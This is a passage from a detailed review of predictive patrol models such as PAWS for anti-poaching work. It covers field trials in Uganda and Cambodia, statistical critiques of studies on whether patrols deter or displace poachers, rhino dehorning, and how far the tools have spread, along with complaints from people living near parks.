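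One way to allow for both is to assume that each kilometre walked has a fixed chance of revealing poaching in a cell where it occurs. If that chance is 20%, the finds in Murchison Falls imply that poachers used about 63% of the high-risk cells, 58% of the medium-risk ones and 30% of the low-risk ones. The 20% is a guess, and a higher value would bring these estimates closer to the plain shares in the table. On this reading, the model identified the quieter places well but was less successful at telling high risk from medium.

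Xu and colleagues interpret the extra walking as a sign that the rangers already sensed which blocks were worth their time. That is plausible, and if it's right, the model's predictions partly repeated what the rangers knew. But a team that finds a snare may also stay to look for more, in which case the finds caused the extra kilometres. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

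This problem is minor in Srepok, because rangers patrolled 2.3 to 2.8 kilometres per cell in all three groups. High-risk blocks had about three times as many finds as medium-risk ones by either measure, and low-risk blocks had none. This is the strongest result of the five trials. The reported p-values for Srepok are 0.023 and 0.007, and a plain chi-squared test on the first trial's counts gives about 0.0003.

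All of these p-values are calculated as if each cell were a separate piece of evidence, which exaggerates how much evidence there is. The cells come in blocks, and one hunter's snares can extend across several neighbouring cells. With only five blocks per group in Srepok, two busy hunters could produce most of the high-risk finds, much as a single area did in Queen Elizabeth. The overall result is more credible because the order was the same in two countries, with foot patrols in one and motorbikes in the other.

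### A thousand snares in a month

In the first month of the Srepok trial, rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with the two or three hundred they told the researchers was normal. They also confiscated a firearm and saw three groups of poachers but did not catch them. Because the snare counts are a before-and-after comparison, several things besides the model could explain the increase.

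- December falls in the dry season, when rangers can reach more of the park, while an average over all months includes the wet ones.
- Snares pile up in places where nobody looks. The first thorough visit to a neglected block collects the work of many months, and a second visit would find far fewer.
- The park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, so the average may partly describe a smaller force.
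- Snares come in sets. If hunters in Srepok set as many as commercial hunters in Africa, who commonly keep 60 to 100 at a time, a dozen of them could account for the whole thousand.
- The rangers knew that outsiders were studying their patrols, and people often work harder when someone is watching.

The trial's own records also suggest that rangers found many of the snares outside the test blocks, possibly on ordinary patrols. Rangers reported poaching in 32 cells that month, but the test blocks had finds in only 19 cells over two months. At least 13 of the 32 cells must therefore have been outside the blocks, unless the two figures count different things.

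In discussing the INTERCEPT trial, Xu and colleagues warn against comparing results from different periods, because ranger numbers and threats change quickly. They recommend self-contained experiments, in which the groups run side by side. In their example, illegal logging surged in a park near Srepok in March 2019, and managers sent some of Srepok's rangers there to help. That would have distorted any comparison with an earlier month, but it matters much less for a comparison between risk groups in the same month.

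### What the trials compared

None of the trials compared the model with rangers' judgement. A low-risk group shows whether the model can tell good places to search from bad ones, but a manager who already has a patrol plan wants to know whether the model's plan is better. A ranger with ten years in the park might have sorted the same blocks equally well, and so might a simple rule such as "search near roads and water". Comparing the model with rangers would take a third set of blocks, chosen by experienced rangers before they saw the map.

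The trials also left out some blocks with intermediate predictions. In Srepok, the researchers excluded those between the 20th and 40th percentiles and between the 60th and 80th. This is sensible in a small trial because it makes differences easier to detect with few patrols. But a real patrol plan has to choose among all the blocks, including many with nearly equal predictions, where the model's advice is less reliable.

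Rangers may find a larger share of the snares in some risk groups than in others, even when they walk the same distance in each. If the low-risk blocks have thicker undergrowth, rangers will miss more snares there, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Researchers could correct for this with hidden dummy snares, which van Doormaal and colleagues used in an experiment. They could put the same number of dummies in every risk group, measure how many the rangers find in each, and adjust the count of real snares accordingly. No trial of a predictive model has done this.

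Research on patrols in general is often less well designed than these trials. Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, began with 57 studies and found only 15 that both measured wildlife numbers and compared them with a place or time without patrols. The field tests of predictive models have comparison groups, but they count what patrols find, and none measured whether more animals survived.

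### Poachers had little time to react

In each trial, the researchers tested a ranking of places before rangers had reorganised their patrols around it for long, if at all. The poachers in Murchison Falls and Srepok had seen few patrols in the chosen blocks, so they had little to react to when the trials began. A ranking could be accurate in these conditions but fail in a park that follows it for years.

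The trials were also too short to show much of a reaction from poachers. Xu and colleagues found that extra patrolling reduced later poaching more when rangers kept it up for a year than when they did so for one or three months. No trial with a comparison group ran longer than five months, unless the eight-month figure for Queen Elizabeth is correct.

Srepok's second trial comes closest to testing whether hunters adapt. By February 2019, they had experienced two months of patrols in the blocks from the first trial, while the model's training records still ended in April 2018. Patrols again made finds in about a third of the high-risk cells and none of the low-risk cells. So hunters either stayed where they were or moved to places that the model also rated as risky. But only nine cells had finds, and the team made new predictions for the second trial, so its blocks may have differed from those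 in the first. Two months of light patrolling may also have been too little to make hunters move.

Adaptation matters most for the advice Xu and colleagues draw from Srepok, that rangers can "confidently spend less time patrolling" in the low-risk regions. But finding no poaching in 36 low-risk cells doesn't justify that much confidence. If each kilometre patrolled again has a 20% chance of revealing poaching, the rangers had about a 41% chance of noticing it in a low-risk cell that poachers were using. Even if poachers used one low-risk cell in ten, rangers would find nothing in any of the 36 about 22% of the time.

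More seriously, following the advice would change the conditions that produced the result. Rangers found nothing in the low-risk blocks while they patrolled all three groups about equally. If they then stop going there, hunters can move in without appearing in the records, as in the example of the two valleys.

A trial could test, at moderate cost, whether poachers move away from patrols. For a year or two, rangers would follow the risk map in most of the park but keep patrolling a fixed sample of high-, medium- and low-risk blocks with equal effort, without being told each block's risk level. If poachers did move away, finds in the low-risk sample would rise and the model's ranking would get steadily worse. The trial would need more than 15 blocks, because with so few finds per month a real change would be hard to tell from chance.

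### Plans for new trials since 2020

Since the Srepok trials, researchers have published more plans for field tests than results. When Kong and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they cited no tests with rangers later than those in Murchison Falls and Srepok. The pilots they plan for WildFlow copy the earlier trials' design, with rarely patrolled regions, three risk groups and no labels.

The planned pilots will keep patrol effort similar across the three groups, an important change that would remove the main ambiguity in the Murchison Falls results. They will measure snares per kilometre as well as comparing the groups. The plan is to compare the model's advice with the rangers' intuition only when the tool is introduced more widely. If the pilots are as short as the earlier ones, they will have the same difficulty with poachers' adaptation.

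*Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024) describes a method for dividing patrols between professional rangers and local villagers. The researchers applied it to a reserve with Manchurian tigers in northeast China, which they split into 21 regions of two by two kilometres. Extra money is better spent on hiring rangers if rangers have an effectiveness of 0.8 and villagers 0.2, but nobody has measured either number there. If these values are the chance of finding what is in a region, 0.8 is far higher than searchers achieved in the dummy-snare experiments. The team plans to measure both values with a contest in which people search for poaching tools at known locations.

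Emogor's project in Nigeria could provide data that all the earlier trials lacked. The hunters who carry his GPS units record where they walk, where they catch animals, and which species they catch. Researchers could compare a model's risk map directly with these records, without depending on what rangers happen to find. But hunters who agree to carry a tracker may not be typical, and they may avoid some places because they know someone will see their routes.

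## Measuring whether patrols deter poachers or move them

The field trials showed where rangers find snares, but they were too short to show what hunters did afterwards. Rangers miss most of the snares they walk past, so if hunters replace the ones they lose, even the best choice of routes will save few animals. Patrols do much more good if they persuade hunters to stop, and much less if hunters move to the next valley. To find out which happens, researchers have to rely mainly on the rangers' own records, because usually only the patrol that finds a snare reports it.

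### Why finds per kilometre can mislead

Parks often track finds per kilometre of patrol. *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* (Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model of hunters and rangers to test whether a fall in this figure is a sign that hunters are giving up. In the model, the snares present each month are the new ones plus those left over from the month before. Rangers find a share of them that grows with patrol effort.

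This measurement can go wrong in a valley that rangers have neglected for years. Suppose hunters set ten new snares there every month and a tenth of the old ones rot or break, so the number levels off at 100. Rangers then start to walk 100 kilometres a month in the valley and find 40% of the snares each month, about the share that three searches found in one of the dummy-snare experiments in Cambodia.

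| Month of patrols | New snares set | Snares in the valley | Snares found | Finds per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 10 | 45 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 10 | 34 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 0.10 |

Finds per kilometre fall by three quarters in five months, even though the hunters set ten snares every month. The patrols help by leaving fewer snares to catch animals, but they have not deterred anyone, and snares will build up in the valley again if the rangers leave. Finds would fall less across a whole park, where patrols find a much lower share of the snares. Dobson and colleagues assume in their model that patrols find at most 6% of the illegal activity present, a rate they took from a real data set. At that rate, finds in the example would still end up a third lower.

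Hunters may also set fewer snares because the animals have migrated or demand for meat has dropped, or they may set as many as before and hide them better. Some researchers therefore plot snares found per kilometre against patrol effort and take a downward slope as evidence of deterrence. This fails when effort and finds follow trends with unrelated causes. For example, a park might hire rangers while the price of meat falls. Over four months the rangers walk 100, 130, 120 and 150 kilometres, and finds per kilometre go from 0.10 to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. The slope is downward even if the falling price caused the whole decline.

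To fix this, Dobson and colleagues compare the change in patrol distance with the change in finds per kilometre the following month. In this example, finds per kilometre fell by 0.01 both in the month after patrols increased by 30 kilometres and in the month after they decreased by 10 kilometres, so the patrols made no difference. If patrols had deterred hunters, finds per kilometre would have fallen further after the increase than after the decrease.

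The researchers tried both kinds of plot on 24 simulated parks. Patrol effort was steady, rising or falling, and in most of the parks poaching changed by up to 50% for outside reasons. In half of the parks, patrols also deterred up to 20% of poaching. The ordinary plots did not reliably show which parks had deterrence, but the plots of changes did if the researchers knew roughly how long poachers take to react.

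Nobody knows how long that delay is for real hunters. The plot of changes would also give the wrong answer for the neglected valley, because the drop there comes right after patrolling rises, as it would if patrols deterred hunters. Dobson and colleagues advise against combining different crimes, because their signs last for different lengths of time. Their model also treats the park as a single unit, so it cannot show whether hunters who leave one valley go home or move to another.

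### Nyungwe and four other protected areas

Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018), in *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, analysed ten years of patrol records from Nyungwe, a mountain forest park in Rwanda. They estimated that signs of poaching at a site have a 7% chance of disappearing within a year if rangers never visit, a 20% chance with 20 visits a year and a 57% chance with 50. At those rates, poaching would last about 14 years on average at a site with no visits and less than two years at a site with 50 visits a year.

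The three figures lie almost on a straight line on the log-odds scale, with each visit adding about 0.06. The researchers probably took them from a single fitted curve, so the 57% depends on the shape of the curve as well as on how many sites had 50 visits.

The result fits deterrence and the neglected valley equally well. Rangers who come every week clear the snares, so the signs can disappear while the hunter keeps trying. Rangers also visit some sites more often for reasons such as an easy walk from the post, and those sites may differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues object in *Game Theory on the Ground* that the analysis does not account for how hard rangers were searching at the time. If rangers walk further in places they used to neglect, they will find more snares there, and the places they always visited will look better by comparison. Even if every frequently visited site did become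 safer, the study would not show where the hunters went.

Dancer and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, compared changes in patrolling with later changes in snaring and in signs of people, using records from four protected areas. After patrolling increased, snaring fell at one area and signs of people, a separate category, fell at two. According to Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the analysis found only a weak link between patrolling and snaring, at a delay of one month.

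Four sites and at least two kinds of sign gave eight or more comparisons, and three showed an effect, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. Most of the comparisons showed no effect, perhaps because the patrols deterred nobody or because the records were too noisy to reveal deterrence. Dancer and colleagues could not rule out displacement even where signs of poaching declined, and patrols go mostly to places that are easy to reach.

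### Estimates for single cells in Uganda

Looking at a whole park at once can hide deterrence that happens within a few kilometres. Xu and colleagues therefore analysed one-kilometre cells, using patrol records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls for 2010 to 2016. Their model is

log odds of a find in cell i = aᵢ + β × current patrol effort + γ × past patrol effort

The model learns an attractiveness, aᵢ, for each cell from the data. The β term accounts for rangers finding more when they walk further, and γ measures how poaching responds to earlier patrols. All eight estimates of γ are negative, which the researchers interpret as deterrence.

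The estimates use patrol effort divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much effort varies between observations, so γ has to be converted to an effect per kilometre. For three-month periods in Queen Elizabeth, γ is −0.077 and the standard deviation of past effort is 1.373 kilometres. One extra kilometre of patrol in a cell therefore lowers the odds of a find there in the next three months by about 5%.

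They aren't eight separate pieces of evidence, though, because the Murchison Falls figures nearly duplicate some of the Queen Elizabeth figures. The next table shows them side by side.

| Park | Past effort over | Finds over | Average a | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 3 months | 3 months | −9.284 | 1.076 | −0.162 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 month | 1 month | −9.285 | 1.074 | −0.165 |
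| Murchison Falls | 1 year | 3 months | −9.287 | 1.062 | −0.216 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year | 1 month | −9.287 | 1.061 | −0.217 |
| Murchison Falls | 1 year | 1 year | −8.563 | 2.159 | −0.306 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year | 1 year | −8.559 | 2.159 | −0.306 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 3 months | 3 months | −10.624 | 0.685 | −0.077 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year | 3 months | −10.629 | 0.676 | −0.042 |

Two of the three matching pairs don't cover the same lengths of time. One would expect differences this small from fitting the same data twice with a training method that starts from random values. Most likely, a data file for one park went into the analysis under both names. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which park it was. Only the last two rows, which show the weakest deterrence, have no match. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, the 2021 paper that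 introduced MIRROR, repeats the five Queen Elizabeth rows and leaves out Murchison Falls.

Giving each cell its own attractiveness can also make a find seem to lower the chance of another, even when the two are unrelated. Suppose rangers find snares in a cell in four years out of seven, purely by chance. After a year with a find, three finds remain among the other six years, so the chance of a find the next year is 50%. After a year without one, four remain among the other six, so the chance is 67%. Over 84 months with finds in 48 of them, the same effect shrinks to 57% against 58%.

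One version of the model replaces past effort with past finds. In that version, the apparent deterrence is much stronger for whole years (−0.52) than for single months (−0.14), and the researchers conclude that patrolling works best when rangers sustain it for a year. However, chance alone would produce a difference in that direction. The estimates for past effort are less exposed to this bias, but they can still have some of it because rangers find more when they walk more.

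Xu and colleagues looked for displacement by adding a term for what had happened in the surrounding cells. Its coefficient is positive in all six versions, and they conclude that poachers move to nearby cells.

| Cells included | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.383 | 0.392 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.562 | 0.518 |

The two columns supposedly measure different things. The 2020 paper's formula adds up past finds of poaching in the neighbouring cells, although the surrounding text refers to past patrol effort. The 2021 paper's formula adds up past patrol effort. Both papers report that the effect is strongest in the three-by-three window, but in the 2020 figures it is strongest in the largest window.

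The 2021 table may contain finds as well. Its coefficient for a cell's own past is −0.097 or −0.098, which matches the 2020 estimate for past finds (−0.097) better than the one for past effort (−0.077).

If the term does measure finds, it provides little evidence of displacement. Snares cluster, and a hunter with 60 of them may work several neighbouring cells for months. Finds in one cell would then predict finds in the next because the same hunter is still active in the area, whether or not a patrol has disturbed him.

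The size of the effect also counts against displacement. In the three-by-three window of the 2021 paper, extra effort in a cell lowers that cell's log odds of poaching by 0.098 per standard deviation, while extra effort in the eight neighbours together raises them by 0.696. If this were displacement, a patrol would add at least seven times as much poaching around a cell as it prevented inside it, so patrols would increase poaching overall. It is much more likely that the neighbour term reflects clustering.

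Kong and colleagues nevertheless present displacement to neighbouring cells as an established pattern when they introduce WildFlow. They cite this work and Dancer and colleagues, who could not rule out displacement but did not show it. The pattern may well be real, since hunters in the two valleys would certainly move and many in Uganda might too. But park records do not yet provide convincing evidence of it.

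### The Murchison Falls field test as a natural experiment

In all of these studies, rangers chose where to walk partly by where they expected snares, which weakens the results. A randomised trial would avoid this problem by sending extra patrols to randomly chosen cells. Rachel Guo, then an undergraduate at Harvard, saw that the field test in Murchison Falls came close to such a trial. For five months from November 2017, rangers had gone, at researchers' request, to blocks they normally neglected. This made the test a natural experiment, in which one thing changes for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome.

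Guo, Xu and Perrault (2022), in *Patrols Deter Poachers*, describe how they used it:

1. They matched sites with similar past patrolling but different amounts of patrolling during the test. They also checked that the matched sites were alike in past poaching risk and in distance to the boundary and to patrol posts.
2. They trained a neural network on the patrol records to estimate how likely rangers are to detect poaching after a given number of kilometres.
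3. They used those estimates in a Bayesian calculation to fill in poaching that rangers had probably missed. The logic is that of an occupancy model.
4. They compared poaching after the test with the change in patrolling that the test had caused, using the weights from the matching.

Each additional unit of patrolling lowered the log odds of poaching by an estimated 0.313 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.578). This is a 27% fall in the odds, with a confidence interval of 5% to 44%.

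A later abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, gives a larger estimate, that one extra kilometre of patrol in a square kilometre cuts the probability of poaching in the next month by 45.0%. It draws on 12 years of ranger data and more detailed estimates of what each site is like. Xu's CV of September 2025 lists the full paper, *Quantifying the causal impact of ranger patrol deterrence on wildlife poaching using machine learning*, as under review (Xu, 2025).

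| Analysis | Effect of more patrolling |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Queen Elizabeth, three-month periods | Odds of a find 5% lower per km |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | Odds of poaching 27% lower per unit |
| Later version of the same study | Probability of poaching 45% lower per km |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different parks and periods and the 2022 summary does not define its unit of patrolling. If the unit is a kilometre, the later estimate is much larger. A 45% fall in a probability lowers the log odds by at least 0.6, which is just outside the 2022 interval. A change of that size after refining the analysis suggests that the result depends heavily on modelling choices.

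Before the field test, Xu and colleagues sorted the blocks by predicted risk and kept only those that rangers seldom visited. *On the Effect of Ranger Patrols on Deterring Poaching* (Guo, 2022), the thesis from which this work grew, refers to the sites as randomly selected. Matching on past risk corrects for much of the difference this selection created.

The analysis cannot fully account for how long the rangers chose to stay in the places the researchers sent them. They never reached some of the blocks, and they walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell as in the others. If they stayed longer where they found snares, and hunters kept using those places, the analysis would understate deterrence. It would overstate deterrence if they stayed longer where poaching was unusually heavy that month, because poaching there would have fallen afterwards anyway.

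Removing snares may also account for part of the effect. A snare can stay in place for months, so a patrol that removes it lowers next month's poaching in that cell even if it deters no one. If a kilometre of walking finds 20% of the snares present, clearing old snares could explain a fall of up to about 20%, which leaves more than half of the 45% for deterrence. The split doesn't matter to a manager who only wants fewer snares, but it matters a great deal to a planner who needs to know how hunters will react to a new plan.

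The figure for poaching after the test is partly a model's estimate, because rangers missed much of it. If they went back to their usual routes, they barely visited some of the test cells, and the estimates for those cells depend mostly on the neural network. The network learned how detection rises with effort from patrols that rangers had planned themselves. If rangers always walked furthest where snares were common, the network will overestimate the effect of effort, because some of the extra finds were due to there being more snares to find.

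Displacement could distort the estimate most, because the method compares cells with more patrolling to cells with less. Suppose each group contains 100 snare lines, and the extra patrols push 20 lines from the first group into the second. The first group then has 80 lines, a third fewer than the 120 in the second, although the park still has 200. Counting poaching separately in the ring of cells around each test block would help separate deterrence from displacement. Neither the 2022 summary nor the later abstract gives an estimate of displacement.

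Research on policing is slightly reassuring. Dobson and colleagues point out that criminologists have found only limited evidence of displacement, and that crime sometimes also falls on streets without extra police. But patrols may not have large effects. In a randomised trial in Philadelphia, foot patrols reduced violent crime after 12 weeks, but only in the target areas with the highest crime rates beforehand. Hunters may also move more easily than street criminals, since a snare takes minutes to set and one animal trail is often as good as another.

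The researchers also estimate in the abstract that a better allocation of patrols could increase deterrence by up to 46.6%, with possible savings of $300,685 a year in one park. These figures are calculated, and rangers have not yet tried the new allocation. The researchers find that deterrence is strongest in areas that are easier to reach, so their estimates favour sending more patrols there. That could leave remote areas such as the southeast of Murchison Falls with even less protection, giving hunters more reason to go there. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumption about whether hunters would do so.

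Even with these doubts, the natural experiment is the best evidence so far that patrols reduce poaching where they go. It improves on the earlier work because something other than the rangers' own judgement caused the extra patrols. Dobson and colleagues point to the value of experiments in general, and a follow-up that randomly assigned patrol effort would remove most of the remaining objections.

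### From fewer snares to more animals

Deterrence is meant to save animals, but very few studies measure whether it does. Of the 15 studies of wildlife numbers that Rytwinski and colleagues accepted in their 2026 systematic review, only five also reported that threats such as snares had fallen. Only three of those five compared the threats with a place or time without the patrols. In the other studies, more animals might be the result of patrols, good rainfall, or a nearby village finding other work. The reviewers therefore want researchers to measure threats and wildlife together.

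Most of the evidence on deterrence also concerns snare hunters, who risk losing little more than their wire. Kuiper and colleagues' study of Sabi Sand draws on a standard idea from criminology, that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Rangers rarely catch snare hunters, so this deterrent is weak. *Using a crime prevention framework to evaluate tiger counter-poaching* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in a Southeast Asian rainforest where rangers did raise the certainty of being caught. They improved their performance at three critical stages of an operation, with help from an on-site analyst who studied what had worked, and attempts to poach tigers fell.

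Lam and colleagues think their work explains the fall among Cambodian poachers, and they give three plausible reasons. Team leaders sent home by the authorities found it more costly to try again, others had fewer people to learn from, and word spread in the communities that arrest was now likely. Their account compares before and after, without a comparison forest. But these poachers had reason to expect arrest, a deterrent that patrols against snares mostly lack.

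### Patrols compared with removing the reward

Rhino horn is valuable enough that many poachers accept a serious risk of arrest or death. In a different study in *Science*, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) compared 11 measures against rhino poaching, including ranger patrols, tracking dogs and dehorning, in which a vet sedates the animal and cuts off most of its horn. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos in the 11 reserves between 2017 and 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* (2025).

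The researchers first looked for links between the poaching rate and how intensively each reserve used each measure. They then interviewed managers about how each measure was supposed to work and tested whether the expected steps had happened. For dehorning, they could also compare reserves before and after, and compare dehorned reserves with those whose rhinos still had horns. Eight of the 11 reserves dehorned a total of 2,284 rhinos, and poaching fell by 78%, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT-led study finds dehorning rhinos reduces poaching*.

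The reserves spent about $74 million on anti-poaching work between 2017 and 2021, but the researchers found no clear sign that spending more on patrols and other law enforcement reduced poaching. They suggest that high demand for rhino horn, poverty and corruption keep people poaching even when the risk is high. Dehorning used 1.2% of the rhino protection budget. If that percentage refers to the $74 million, dehorning cost roughly $900,000, or about $390 per animal.

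The patrol game helps explain the gap. If a stump is worth a tenth of a full horn, dehorning lowers a poacher's expected payoff as much as a patrol that stops him nine times out of ten. Dehorning also works whether the poacher has no idea where the patrols are or has bought the patrol plan.

The comparison is biased against patrols in some respects. Every reserve had rangers, so the study could only test whether having more of them made a difference, and it provides little evidence about what would happen without any. Managers also tend to send more rangers where poaching is getting worse, which makes patrols look less effective in records of this kind. Kuiper and colleagues acknowledge that the reserves introduced the measures as part of normal management, without experimental controls. Dehorning also doesn't protect antelope from snares, because the hunters who set them want the whole animal.

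Part of the 78% reduction may also be displacement. Some poachers probably turned to rhinos that still had horns, in neighbouring reserves or further away, which the University of Cape Town's account describes as a critical consideration. If those reserves served as the comparison, the method would exaggerate the benefit, as with the snare lines in Murchison Falls. Poaching fell sharply where rhinos were dehorned, but nobody has established how much it fell across the region.

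Poachers have also adapted to dehorning. Horn grows back, and some poachers kill dehorned animals for the stump or the new growth. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests this is a growing problem, so reserves have to repeat the dehorning and keep patrolling between rounds.

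## Running the system in a park

A park with a good risk map still has to plan patrols with the rangers, vehicles and money it has that month. The planning programs treat these as fixed, although they change often. A manager can usually see when an assumption has failed by comparing the plan with the patrol records.

### Between the plan and the patrol

When rangers leave a planned route to follow a clue, as Srepok's often do, the planner's coverage figures no longer match where the team went. A monthly comparison of the planned kilometres in each cell with the GPS tracks would show how large the gap is.

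Rangers may also depart from a plan because of how their managers judge them. In Mongabay's *A targeted, data-driven approach* (2026), Huu Trung Nguyen, who coordinates an antipoaching unit in Vietnam's Pu Mat National Park, says that many ranger stations have long measured patrols by their number and distance. That gives rangers a reason to prefer easy trails, where they add kilometres without visiting more cells.

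The PAWS route planner assumes that each patrol starts and ends at a post, but Srepok's teams often camp out for several nights. Camping lets them reach remote cells, but it also makes each day's patrol depend on the day before. Suppose the team in the two valleys worth 10 and 6 picks a valley with the usual odds, north five times in eight, and then camps there for four days. A hunter who notices the camp on the first day can spend the other three in the other valley, which raises his average from 3.75 a day to about 6.6. The manager would discover this only by having someone search the other valley soon after a trip.

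Motorbikes make patrol effort harder to measure because their rebuilt routes are less accurate and riders probably see less per kilometre than rangers on foot. SMART records the means of transport, so a manager can calculate finds per kilometre separately for each. If the two rates differ a lot, a model that adds up all the kilometres is treating two different kinds of search as the same.

Managers also send rangers elsewhere at short notice, as Srepok's did in March 2019 to deal with illegal logging in a nearby park. Cutting every patrol in proportion is not the best plan for a smaller force. If the valley team works only half the days but keeps its five-to-three split, the hunter can expect 6.9 in the north. If it spends 44% of all days in the north and 6% in the south, he can expect only 5.6. The manager has to run the planner again, and should record the absence so that nobody later mistakes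 it for a quiet season.

Changes in funding affect the size of the force for longer. The Uganda Wildlife Authority had at least 2,000 rangers when it advertised 850 more jobs in February 2026, according to Pulitzer Center's *From Spy Tech to Army in the Parks* (2026). But much of the US funding for conservation in Uganda ended after the US government dismantled its aid agency in 2025, as Pulitzer Center's *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (2026) reports. A model trained on a small force's patrols has no records of how poachers react to a large force. Before the season starts, a manager can list the cells where the new plan assigns more patrol effort than any training record contains, and treat the predictions there as guesses.

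Patrol records are least useful when the market changes. Suppose a new buyer for pangolin scales raises the value of the third valley from 2 to 8. The old plan never sends rangers there, so a hunter takes 8 every day, while a plan based on the new values would limit him to about 5.1. Rangers following the old plan won't notice the change, so the park has to learn of it from other sources. Pu Mat's unit uses SMART to keep profiles of suspected hunters and of places linked to the wildlife trade. That trade has become less open.

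Hunters in Pu Mat have also changed their methods. Members of the unit told Mongabay that they now find single snares hidden in vegetation more often than long lines of them. Hunters use temporary camps, move more often, and sometimes avoid routes with cameras. The unit also finds far fewer snares than before, which its members take as a sign that hunting has declined.

There may be fewer snares, but patrols would also find fewer if hunters were hiding them better. If patrols used to find 40% of the snares and now find 10%, the count drops by three quarters even if the number in the forest hasn't changed. The unit's other evidence is a pig nest, otters and signs of pangolins, some of them in areas where hunting used to be heavy. These sightings are encouraging, but they don't measure a trend. Hiding dummy snares every year, the way hunters currently hide theirs, would show whether rangers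 had become less likely to find them.

### How far PAWS has spread

In 2019 Xu and colleagues described their work as part of an effort to expand PAWS to 800 parks through SMART. Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019) called the project "poised for implementation" in reserves around the world. In 2020 Mongabay reported that risk maps would come with the next version of SMART.

PAWS reached parks as a test release with SMART 7, according to SMART's account of a field visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize. Rangers and researchers visited some of the places that PAWS marked as high-risk, including some the rangers already knew well and others off their trails. The group recorded hunters' bait and illegal logging. Nobody sets snares in Rio Bravo, so the visit tested a model proven on snares against a different problem, and it included no low-risk areas for comparison.

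Xu (2022), in *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Wildlife Conservation*, names 11 parks on a poster about PAWS, among them Murchison Falls, Srepok, Pu Mat, Rio Bravo and Kafue in Zambia. SciTechDaily quotes Tambe as saying that Xu's effort made the software available to hundreds of parks. Availability is a much weaker claim than use, and recent accounts of three of the 11 parks describe their technology without mentioning PAWS:

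- In Murchison Falls, the Uganda Wildlife Authority now calls EarthRanger its main tool.
- Kafue's managers combine EarthRanger with SMART, as described in Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025).
- Pu Mat's unit talks about AI that analyses patrol data as something that may help in future.

None of these accounts mentions a park that planned its patrols with PAWS in 2025 or 2026, though some parks may still use the risk maps without journalists having reported it. There is evidence of a few trials and a test release, but not of routine use in 800 parks.

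SMART, the software that PAWS was built into, is also due to be replaced. Mongabay reported in March 2026 that SERCA, which merges SMART and EarthRanger, would start to appear before the end of the year and that SMART would eventually close. WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025) mentions AI only as one of the innovations the alliance could adopt. Someone will probably have to rebuild PAWS for the new system. Xu has been SMART's AI lead since 2022, so the partnership has someone who could do it.

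EarthRanger does a simpler job and has spread much further, to more than 900 sites in over 80 countries. It shows a live map and sends an alert when a ranger, vehicle or collared animal crosses a chosen line, so it doesn't need a model of how poachers behave. The African Wildlife Foundation's *Seeing the Unseen* describes new solar-powered EarthRanger control rooms in the Bili-Uélé reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some uses have little to do with poaching. In Geographical's *The free technology platform transforming conservation worldwide* (2026), Joanna Eede visits elephant researchers in northern Kenya who also need the data to protect the animals' migration routes.

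A live map helps less against snares, which send no signal. The map can show a manager which valleys rangers have neglected this month, but not where hunters will go next. In Kafue, patrols covered over 210,000 kilometres in 2021 and caught 322 people, about one per 650 kilometres. Drew Cronin, who helps lead the SMART Partnership, told Mongabay that threats fell and carnivore numbers held steady or rose, but he offered no comparison with a similar area without the software.

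Cronin also gives a reason why prediction has lagged. He says the work is more about finding out what a practitioner in Zambia needs than about "pushing the newest and greatest AI algorithm" on that person. Many parks need a dedicated analyst just to run SMART.

Research on prediction continues separately. Emogor and his colleagues at Cambridge and Harvard are analysing decades of SMART records from parks in Mozambique, Cameroon, Nigeria and Uganda. They want to build a system that updates patrol plans as new field data arrive. In September 2025 they were still collecting data on hunters' movements and developing prototypes. They intend to check the prototypes against occupancy models. Kong and colleagues plan to add WildFlow to SMART only if their field pilots succeed, and by then they may have to add it to SERCA instead.

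### Complaints from people who live near parks

Laure Joanny, who studied law enforcement technology in conservation at the University of Sheffield, objected to PAWS itself in 2020. She told Mongabay that it does not address people's reasons for poaching, which may include hunger and anger at local rules as well as profit. She also feared that it would draw money and training away from other work, and that rangers would think their employers doubted their ability. Tambe answered that feedback had been mostly positive, and that rangers in Cambodia reported finding 5 to 20 times more snares with PAWS. That increase is larger than the one the researchers published for Srepok, and it has the same weakness of comparing one period with another.

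The stronger complaints are about live tracking and armed patrols, but the same rangers would carry out a PAWS plan. Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old who lives beside Murchison Falls, told Pulitzer Center that rangers arrested him in December 2025 while he was grazing cattle on his family's land, and beat him. A court released him for lack of evidence. His father says a clerk withheld the release papers until he paid a bribe of about $135. Ben Okello, a local councillor, says arrests have increased since the Authority stepped up its surveillance. He says residents complain most about brutality and about all wildlife cases going to a single court, which makes it hard for families to follow trials.

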